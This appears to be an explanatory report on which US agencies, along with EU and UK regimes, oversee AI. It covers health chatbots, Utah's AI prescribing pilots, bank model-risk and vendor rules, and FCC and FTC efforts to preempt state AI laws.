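The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects medical records. HIPAA binds only certain organizations, mainly health plans, most health care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into a chatbot the hospital has licensed, HIPAA applies to the hospital and normally to the chatbot company as its contractor. If the patient types the same symptoms into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually doesn't apply.

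The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA, and it counts sharing data without the user's permission as a breach. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against the drug-discount company GoodRx, which had passed users' health information to advertisers. The rule defines a personal health record as one that can draw information from multiple sources. A chatbot that imports clinic records and fitness tracker data probably qualifies, while one that stores only what its user typed may not.

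The FTC can also act against deceptive claims, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to hand over information about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. Such an inquiry sets no safety standard and can end without a case against anyone. The FTC also does not check medical advice before a product is released. If a company is honest about its chatbot's limits, the agency has little deception to pursue, even if the advice is bad.

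Since 2025, Medicare has paid clinicians for supplying certain digital mental health devices, but only ones the FDA has authorized. That gives a company a reason to seek authorization even if it could have sold a similar product for wellness. The incentive doesn't affect companies that offer a chatbot for free or by monthly subscription and never planned to bill Medicare. The FDA is also running a pilot called TEMPO that lets some companies collect data on real patients without getting authorization first. One participant, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone.

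State medical boards license and discipline doctors. They can punish a doctor who relies carelessly on a chatbot, but a chatbot has no license for them to suspend. States can still forbid unlicensed practice, and in August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. Its chatbot asks patients about their symptoms, their other drugs and any changes in their medical history. If the system finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, and the patient pays $4. Otherwise, it offers a video call with a doctor. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression.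 The system can't renew controlled drugs or change a treatment.

A second pilot goes further. In October 2026 Utah approved an AI from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Both companies start with full review by physicians and then loosen it:

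| Physician review | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 | Up to the 500th patient |
| Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% | A weekly sample |

Accounts of Doctronic's first stage differ. Stanford Health Policy describes it as covering 250 patients, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes it as covering 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would take far longer. A practitioner was still authorizing every request about three months after the launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

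By then the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is weak evidence about the AI acting alone, since a practitioner could have stopped each mistake. The cases where the AI and the clinicians disagreed are more informative, and Doctronic rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

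Sampling will also miss rare errors. If 10 of 10,000 renewals are dangerous, a random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of them (0.9¹⁰), and a 5% sample about a 60% chance.

Utah treats medical advice from a chatbot as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the director of Utah's AI office based the state's claim to authority on its professional practice laws. The office can waive the state's rules on unprofessional conduct for companies in its "regulatory sandbox", a program for supervised experiments, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it did so for Doctronic. The state senator behind the sandbox law uses the phrase "doctor, not device" to describe Utah's approach.

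But a state can't waive federal device law, and Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the renewal software is a device under the FDA's own guidance. The software probably doesn't qualify for any exclusion. It fails conditions 3 and 4 because it deals with patients and makes the decision itself, and treating hypertension isn't wellness. Classifying the software as a doctor wouldn't stop it from being a device, just as a scalpel is a device even though surgery is the practice of medicine.

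The FDA has not taken a clear position. Dinsmore reports that it declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the agency had made no public comment and, according to Doctronic, had not been in contact with the company. Yet the August discussion paper, as Innolitics describes it, uses autonomous prescribing of antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as one example of how to rank the risks of generative AI functions. The paper sets no policy, but that example fits poorly with the idea that prescribing software is purely a state matter. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, and Bressman takes the proposal as a sign that the law is at least unsettled without it.

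Utah's own agencies disagree too. On April 20, 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the AI office to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Law360 reports that the board has also questioned whether the program is legal. This is a turf dispute in the strict sense because the office has authorized something the board normally reserves for the people it licenses.

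Bressman would prefer to license medical AI under national standards, much as states license doctors who have met similar requirements. The FDA is considering a similar approach. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the agency's proposed tests as modeled on medical training, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation. Utah's stages of review also resemble the supervision of a junior doctor. The state and federal approaches are therefore closer in method than in law, and the main dispute is over who gives permission.

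### The model behind the product

Regulators' roles are most settled when a clinician remains in charge. The FDA reviews the software, the state licenses the clinician, and HIPAA covers the records. UpDoc's product fits this pattern. The FTC's breach rule avoids conflicting with HIPAA by exempting organizations that HIPAA already covers. The open disputes are over software that acts without a clinician and wellness products that people use as treatment.

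No health agency has taken responsibility for the general-purpose model itself. In the discussion paper, the FDA would have the device maker evaluate the finished product, not the model alone. But the developer can change the model at any time, and one update could alter many medical products at once. The FDA asks how device makers might detect such changes, for example through contracts that require the developer to notify them.

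It also suggests a voluntary file in which a developer could confidentially describe its model's training data, known failures in health care and plans for updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the paper's questions was what would make these files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

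## How do financial regulators reach a model that banks only rent?

Financial regulators mostly reach the model through the bank. A bank is a regulated firm whatever software it uses, whereas a company can often keep its chatbot outside the FDA's jurisdiction by not offering it as a medical product. The bank also remains responsible for work it pays another company to do. Bank supervisors rarely regulate an AI developer, but they can ask a bank how it chose and tested a model and what it would do if the model failed.

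Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises companies that own banks and state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are member-owned. All four agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they would typically review AI as part of their broader examinations, according to Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations.

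### Model risk management

Banks relied on statistical models long before chatbots existed, and a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose can lose a bank a lot of money. The Federal Reserve and the OCC published guidance on managing this risk in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A typical example takes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and estimates the chance of default. The bank should validate such a model in three ways:

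- Conceptual soundness: are the design, data and assumptions reasonable?
- Outcomes analysis: do the model's estimates match what happened?
- Ongoing monitoring: does the model still work as customers and markets change?

Outcomes analysis is fairly simple for a model that predicts loan defaults. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default, and if 90 do, something is wrong. A chatbot's answer to a question about overdraft fees has no comparable score.

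A footnote excludes generative AI from the guidance, along with agentic AI, which can take actions such as making a payment. The reason given is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants. It does not cover a language model that reads each application and recommends a decision, although that model is harder to check. A lender using the language model must rely on its own risk management to decide what controls it needs.

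The guidance is not binding even where it applies. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the OCC's 1997 instructions to examiners on credit scoring, and said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

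Later in the year the OCC partly filled this gap for its own examiners with a framework for generative and agentic AI in lending, customer service and other bank business (OCC, 2026). It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term used in an executive order of October 2026. The framework suggests that controls should depend more on what happens if the system fails than on its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may need tighter limits than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework gives examiners sixteen areas to consider, including human control, testing and vendors, but it mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

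State attorneys general want Congress to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a related complaint from the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who says recent policies make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, which could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

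There is a case for the exclusion, since tests designed for models that estimate loan defaults might produce a lot of paperwork about chatbots and little safety. But better questions from supervisors probably won't change much if supervisors have less freedom to criticize bad answers.

### From the bank's contract to the vendor's premises

Under the 2026 guidance, a bank should validate a conventional model it buys from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code, data or method secret. The bank should learn what it can about the design and then check the results. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists "streamlined" expectations for validating vendors' models among the main changes from 2011.

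Generative models still come under the separate guidance on third parties that the three bank regulators issued jointly in 2023. It covers planning, vetting the vendor, negotiating the contract, monitoring the vendor and ending the contract. For a rented model, the contract might require the developer to give notice before changing the model, share test results and keep customer data private. A large bank may get such terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract.

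Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company for a service the Act covers, the bank's federal supervisor can examine that service as if the bank performed it itself. Regulators can examine a bank's cloud provider on site, as the Federal Reserve did in April 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Service Providers and Credit Unions*.

How far this power extends to a general-purpose model is less clear. The Act's list of services includes bookkeeping and "statistical" work, and scoring loan applicants seems close to that. The model's original training is harder to describe as a service to a bank that rented it a year later. An examiner might have a good claim to see how the developer runs the service for the bank, but a weaker one to see how it built the model. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring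 to the agency.

The NCUA can't examine vendors. It had temporary authority to do so under a law that prepared financial institutions for possible computer date errors in 2000. GAO suggested in 2015 that Congress consider giving the agency this power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. This matters because credit unions and smaller banks often depend on vendors for AI models, as GAO's Mike Clements said in a podcast that MeriTalk quotes.

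The NCUA's own chairman, Kyle Hauptman, worries that the added regulation might lead vendors to offer credit unions fewer or worse services. Vendors already concentrate on banks because banks hold ten times as much in deposits as credit unions do. The Credit Union Connection agrees, and doubts that the NCUA, with one board member and a much smaller staff, can write the more detailed AI guidance that GAO wants. Hauptman's objection seems strongest for small vendors that serve only credit unions. A developer that also sells to banks can already expect visits from bank examiners, and the NCUA could join them.

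### One lender and its regulators

Suppose a lender rents a general-purpose model to screen loan applicants and answer customers' questions. Several regulators may have a claim, depending on what kind of company the lender is:

| Regulator | When it has a claim | Main concern | Reach to the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCC | The lender is a national bank | Safety of the bank and compliance with law | Can examine covered services to the bank |
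| Federal Reserve | The lender is a state-chartered member bank, or a company that owns a bank | Same | Same, for services to member banks |
| FDIC | The lender is another state-chartered bank with insured deposits | Same | Same |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | The lender is a bank with over $10 billion in assets, or one of certain nonbank lenders | Treatment of borrowers | Can examine companies that provide services to lenders it supervises |
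| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The lender sells securities to the public | Honesty toward investors, including about AI | No general power to examine vendors |
| State regulators | The lender has a state charter or license | Safety and state consumer law | Varies by state |

The three federal bank regulators mostly supervise different banks, so they seldom duplicate one another's work at the same lender. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) jointly asked the public how financial institutions use and control AI, and the CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views* listed credit underwriting among those uses.

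Duplication is more likely between federal and state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their association has published questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC's framework has its own illustrative tiers. A bank normally has either a state or a national charter and won't face both, but a vendor that sells to both kinds of bank may have to answer both sets of questions. When state and federal examiners take turns examining a bank, the same chatbot may get a stricter review one year than the next, as happened with bank ratings.

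A customer service mistake can also lead several regulators to investigate. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a borrower that skipping a payment carries no penalty, the CFPB may see deception, the bank's supervisor may see poor controls, and the state may see a breach of its own consumer law. The bank may have to answer three inquiries, but it can satisfy all of them by correcting the chatbot and compensating the borrower.

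Credit denials are harder because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to be able to give the specific, principal reasons for turning someone down, and those reasons must be factors it really considered. Telling an applicant "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. Bank guidance allows for vendors that keep their methods secret, but Regulation B has no exception for a lender whose vendor won't explain. A lender could therefore satisfy an examiner that the model predicts defaults well and still be unable to write a lawful denial letter.

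For example, suppose the model rejects an applicant who earns $48,000 a year, spends 45% of that on debt payments and has paid late twice. The lender could look for the reason by resubmitting the application with one fact changed, rather than by asking the model, because language models can give plausible explanations that do not match what produced their answers. If the model approves the applicant when debt payments fall to 35%, but still rejects the applicant when only the late payments are removed, the lender has some evidence that debt was a principal reason.

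This test needs no cooperation from the developer, but it can mislead. Two facts may matter only in combination, or the model may give a different answer to the same application on another day. The developer may also have updated the model since the decision. It is safer for the rented model to extract figures from the applicant's documents and for a conventional scoring model to make the decision. The reasons then come from the scoring model, which the 2026 guidance covers. The lender still has to check that the rented model copied the figures correctly.

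### Many banks on one model

A bank can manage its vendor well and still add to a risk its supervisor doesn't see, which is that many banks will lose service at once. Suppose ten banks each rent a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks lose service on the same day is about one in 41 million. If all ten banks rent the same model, the chance is one in a hundred. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so an examiner who looks at one bank at a time won't see the difference.

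Banks may not know that they share a concentration risk. Three banks could buy customer-service software from three companies that all run it on the same model. The 2026 guidance asks a bank to consider whether several of its models share assumptions or data, but this covers only the models inside one bank.

Trouble can spread through outages. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports a European Central Bank warning that it could also spread through similar investment decisions, as banks and funds come to depend on a few US suppliers. Similarly, if many lenders use one model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects may be turned down by all of them.

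It is hard to say how likely a serious failure is. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), but that figure covers all kinds of technology suppliers. Regulators are trying to contain the risks of AI, according to six people familiar with their efforts cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

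### How the EU and Britain reach vendors directly

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives regulators information that a supervisor of one bank lacks: which technology providers many financial firms share. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, find these providers by combining the registers that firms keep of their technology contracts. The authorities can then designate a provider as critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists criteria including the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that depend on the provider and how concentrated that dependence is. The authorities also consider whether firms could switch to another provider.

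A lead overseer can then demand information from the provider, inspect it and issue recommendations. A provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face fines, but these don't directly enforce the recommendations. If a provider ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. Regulators may have even less control over US companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about regulators' power over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

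Britain's critical third parties regime grew out of a similar concern. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate providers. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee them together, but only for the services the financial system depends on. Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*.

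No specialist AI developer had been designated under either regime by early December 2026. The EU's November 2025 list of 19 providers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026 said AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable.

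Britain has designated nine companies as critical third parties. The first four, designated in July 2026, were subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The other five are BlackRock, Bloomberg, the payments companies Bottomline and Form3, and the financial technology company Broadridge (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

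These lists partly cover AI. Google and Microsoft develop models themselves, and banks can rent other developers' models through the big cloud services. But a regulator that oversees a cloud service for its reliability does not necessarily examine every model that runs on it.

The US approach is broader in one respect, because a supervisor can examine a covered service even if only one small bank uses it. But the Bank Service Company Act has no process for identifying a vendor on which the whole financial system depends. The EU and UK regimes have such a process, but their purpose is to keep services secure and running. Even if regulators designated the developer of the lender's model, the developer would not have to tell the lender why the model turned an applicant down.

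## Do communications or consumer-protection agencies regulate what a model says?

Neither the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has general power over what a model says. The FCC regulates the networks and broadcasters that carry messages, and the FTC regulates how companies treat their customers. A chatbot's words can still fall under the FCC's authority, for example if a company plays them in automated phone calls, or under the FTC's if a company lies about how the chatbot produces them. In December 2025, President Trump gave both agencies the job of overriding state AI laws, but it is much less clear whether either has the power to do so.

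### Carriers, calls and commercial claims

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC authority over telephone carriers, broadcasters, and cable and satellite services, but forbids the agency to censor broadcasts. The FCC also enforces a 1991 statute on calls that use artificial voices.

Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the FTC power over unfair or deceptive practices. The Act exempts banks and common carriers, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that a carrier is exempt only for its carrier services, so if a phone company sells a chatbot, the FTC can act against false claims about it. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect the consumer's decision about a product.

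The FTC has applied this test to AI. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, treats these cases as ordinary applications of settled law. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that each case concerned a claim about what a product could do. On that view, the FTC can punish false advertising for a chatbot but not false answers the chatbot gives.

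The FCC's clearest claim to authority over AI concerns phone calls. In January 2024 some New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need consent before using them. The ruling covers true messages as well as false ones, because the statute regulates the method of calling.

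The FCC later fined the political consultant who arranged the calls $6 million for disguising the caller's number, and a carrier that transmitted them paid $1 million. Neither penalty applied to the company that made the voice software. Trial judges may also reject the ruling, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that they need not accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 statute.

### The 2024 dispute over political advertising

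In May 2024 the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed that broadcasters and cable and satellite companies disclose, on air and in their public files, when a political advertisement contains AI-generated content. The proposal did not ban such advertisements or cover streaming services.

The chair of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Sean Cooksey, objected in June that the FCC was intruding on his agency's authority. Congress had given the FEC exclusive authority over civil enforcement of federal campaign finance law, which includes rules on what campaigns must disclose in their advertisements. A few days later the FEC's vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, wrote in support of the FCC, saying that the two agencies had complementary roles and that neither could deal with the whole problem alone.

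The FCC voted 3–2 in July to seek public comment on the proposal. In September the FEC declined to write a rule on AI and instead issued an interpretation that an existing ban on certain fraudulent impersonations by federal candidates applies whatever technology they use. The FCC never adopted its rule, and Brendan Carr, who had voted against it, became the agency's chair in January 2025.

Cooksey was right that the two agencies' rules could apply to the same advertisement, but the duties were different. The FEC regulates the campaign, while the FCC would have regulated the station. Their coverage also differed:

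| Advertisement with AI-generated content | FCC proposal | FEC interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal race, on television | Covered | Covered if a candidate fraudulently impersonates an opponent |
| Federal race, online | Not covered | Same |
| Race for governor, on television | Covered | Not covered |
| Race for governor, online | Not covered | Not covered |

Even if both agencies had acted, an online deepfake in a race for governor would have fallen mainly under state law. Party politics probably mattered as much as the turf dispute. Cooksey and the two FCC commissioners who voted no were Republicans, while Weintraub and the three who voted yes were Democrats.

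### Four agencies and one order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace varied state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that a president generally can't override state laws by order. The order instead gave federal agencies tasks that might help override them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) set out the deadlines for these tasks, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that agencies had missed several.

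| Agency | Task | Deadline | Known progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 2026 | Joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026 |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from those states | March 11, 2026 | Had published neither the list nor the funding rules by late April |
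| FTC | Explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Published a proposal on July 1; still a proposal at the end of August |
| FCC | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce's list | Chair promised to open a proceeding |

The FCC's deadline depends on Commerce's list, so a delay at one agency holds up the other.

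The Justice Department's task relies on the fewest assumptions about agency power. On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to stop a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination from taking effect at the end of June, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A court could accept this argument even if no federal agency had authority over AI.

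It is unclear whether the lawsuit was part of the order's campaign. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. Colorado then repealed and replaced the law in May, before it took effect.

The order also suggests that state AI laws place unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce. Bullock thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed against the best-known laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. States generally lose such cases when they favor their own businesses over out-of-state ones, which these AI laws don't do.

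Commerce's power over money could matter more. The broadband program is worth $42.45 billion. The part at risk is the money that won't go to building networks, which an estimate cited by Bullock puts at more than $21 billion. Congress divided the money among states by a formula, so a state could argue that Commerce has no authority to add a condition about AI. But the statute makes Commerce's funding decisions unusually hard to challenge in court, and a rural state might drop an AI bill to avoid years of litigation. In June 2026, however, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported no indication that the administration had withheld any money. States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

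### Can the FCC override state AI laws?

Carr was looking for such a power before the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* quotes his claim that Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC step in when a state law blocks "modern infrastructure". In September 2025, as part of an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks, the FCC asked whether state AI laws were effectively prohibiting telecommunications services. PYMNTS reported that industry filers urged the agency to read Section 253 as a basis for broad preemption.

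Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* rejects each step of this argument. Section 253 protects the ability to provide a "telecommunications service" and does not mention "modern infrastructure". Telecommunications means, roughly, carrying a customer's message without changing it. A chatbot generates and transforms information, which is closer to the Act's definition of an "information service", where the FCC has much less power. Chatbots also reach users over broadband, which a federal appeals court has ruled is itself an information service.

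Supporters of preemption could turn to the FCC's "ancillary" authority, which lets it regulate a related matter when that is necessary to carry out a duty Congress gave it. Courts interpret this authority narrowly. Besides rejecting the rules on television sets, a court held that the FCC couldn't make broadcasters provide video descriptions, because that would force them to create specific content. Requiring a developer to report on its model seems even further from the agency's duties.

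In December 2025, 23 state attorneys general, including those of Tennessee and Utah, urged the FCC to leave preemption of state AI laws to Congress. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* lists the kinds of law at stake, such as rules on explicit deepfakes, scams and the use of AI to set rents. The attorneys general said none of these was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who also objected because state officials are often the first to receive consumers' complaints.

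A narrower claim might succeed. If a state banned carriers from using AI to route calls or find faults, the FCC could plausibly argue that the law obstructed phone service. But the order asks for a reporting standard for AI models, which would require authority over developers. Bullock knows of no statute that gives the FCC that authority. He also cites Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of preemption, who considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed. Carr has promised to open the proceeding but told lawmakers, according to FedScoop, that the agency is "open-minded" about the outcome.

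### The FTC's theory of accuracy

The FTC voted 2–0 to publish its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output they can.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate output.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other objective is likely to deceive them.
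4. Complying with a state law is no defense.
5. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, federal law overrides it.

The FTC's announcement (2026) mainly concerned "undisclosed ideological objectives". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains that ordinary hallucinations (false statements that a model produces because of technical limitations) don't count as deception by themselves. It adds that a company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, though a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

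The first two steps have little evidence behind them. The three advocacy groups say the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect. The FTC does quote advertising, but companies promise different things. xAI promotes Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic promotes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". In a comment for 21 attorneys general, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that no model is neutral, because developers shape its output through their choice of data and later training. Some of this shaping serves the public, such as training a model not to help people make weapons.

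Accuracy is also hard to define for a general-purpose model because there is no set of known right answers. For example, two users who ask for a summary of the same news story may reasonably want different things.

The third step is sounder, as long as the company made the promise. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, distinguishes the claims a company makes about its model from the statements the model makes. A company that promises a politically neutral chatbot and secretly instructs it to favor one party has deceived its customers. If the company openly sells a partisan chatbot, the FTC has no case, no matter how slanted its answers are.

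The difficulty arises when the company promises nothing about politics, because the FTC would then infer a promise of neutrality from general advertising about solving problems. Moriarty contrasts this with the *International Harvester* case, in which the Commission refused to treat silence alone as deception because such a theory would have almost no limits.

The advocacy groups also object on free-speech grounds. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply is stronger for false advertising than for cases where the FTC itself has to supply the implied promise.

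### Why the statement does little to state law

*The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) describes three main ways federal law can override state law. Congress can say so in a statute, it can regulate a field so completely that it leaves states no room, or a state law can conflict with a federal one. Because the FTC Act doesn't mention preemption and every state has its own consumer-protection law, the FTC can rely only on the third.

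Suppose a developer sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down older people. The developer corrects this to comply with a state discrimination law. On the FTC's theory, an employer who doesn't know about the correction might be misled, but the developer can satisfy both the state law and the FTC by telling the employer. Leaving the tool uncorrected could also break federal law. In 2023, the federal government settled a case against iTutorGroup over software that rejected older applicants.

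The FTC could still argue that a state law is an obstacle to the purpose of federal law, even if companies can obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest it could do so on the grounds that state laws might push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The FTC's proposal cites a 1988 Supreme Court case about gas pipelines, but in that case Congress had given a federal regulator detailed control over the industry, and Section 5 gives the FTC no such control over AI. Moriarty also recalls that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this type of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

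The Colorado law is also a weak example of a law that requires deception, because it requires giving people more information. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, requires documentation from developers and notices to people affected by certain automated decisions. It makes developers liable for unlawful discrimination only in uses they intended, marketed or otherwise supported, but the FTC still objects that a developer might be liable for what its customers do.

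Even a final policy statement would not have the force of law. The FCC tried to enforce its 2005 open-internet principles against Comcast, but a federal appeals court threw out its order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to a duty Congress had given it. Jung thinks the FTC would need a formal rule, which could take years and would require evidence that the deception is widespread. The three advocacy groups doubt that even a rule would be enough, because Congress never clearly gave the FTC power to set standards for AI output.

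The proposal could still lead developers to change their models to avoid an expensive FTC investigation, whether or not a court would accept the theory.

### Declining to be the AI regulator

Eleven weeks before the FTC published the proposal, Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency shouldn't be a general regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). He said the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud carried out with AI.

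This position is consistent because the FTC can punish a false claim about a chatbot without regulating how companies build chatbots, just as it can punish a false claim about a car's fuel economy without regulating how they build engines. Ferguson's record partly fits this distinction. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought it wrong to punish a developer for what its users might do. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in 2025.

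His dissent in a case about Snap's chatbot is harder to reconcile with the 2026 proposal. The FTC's complaint is not public, but he wrote that it misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. Around the same time, state attorneys general accused Snap of falsely claiming that the chatbot was safe for children. If the FTC's complaint was similar, it concerned a much more explicit claim than the implied claim of neutrality in the 2026 proposal.

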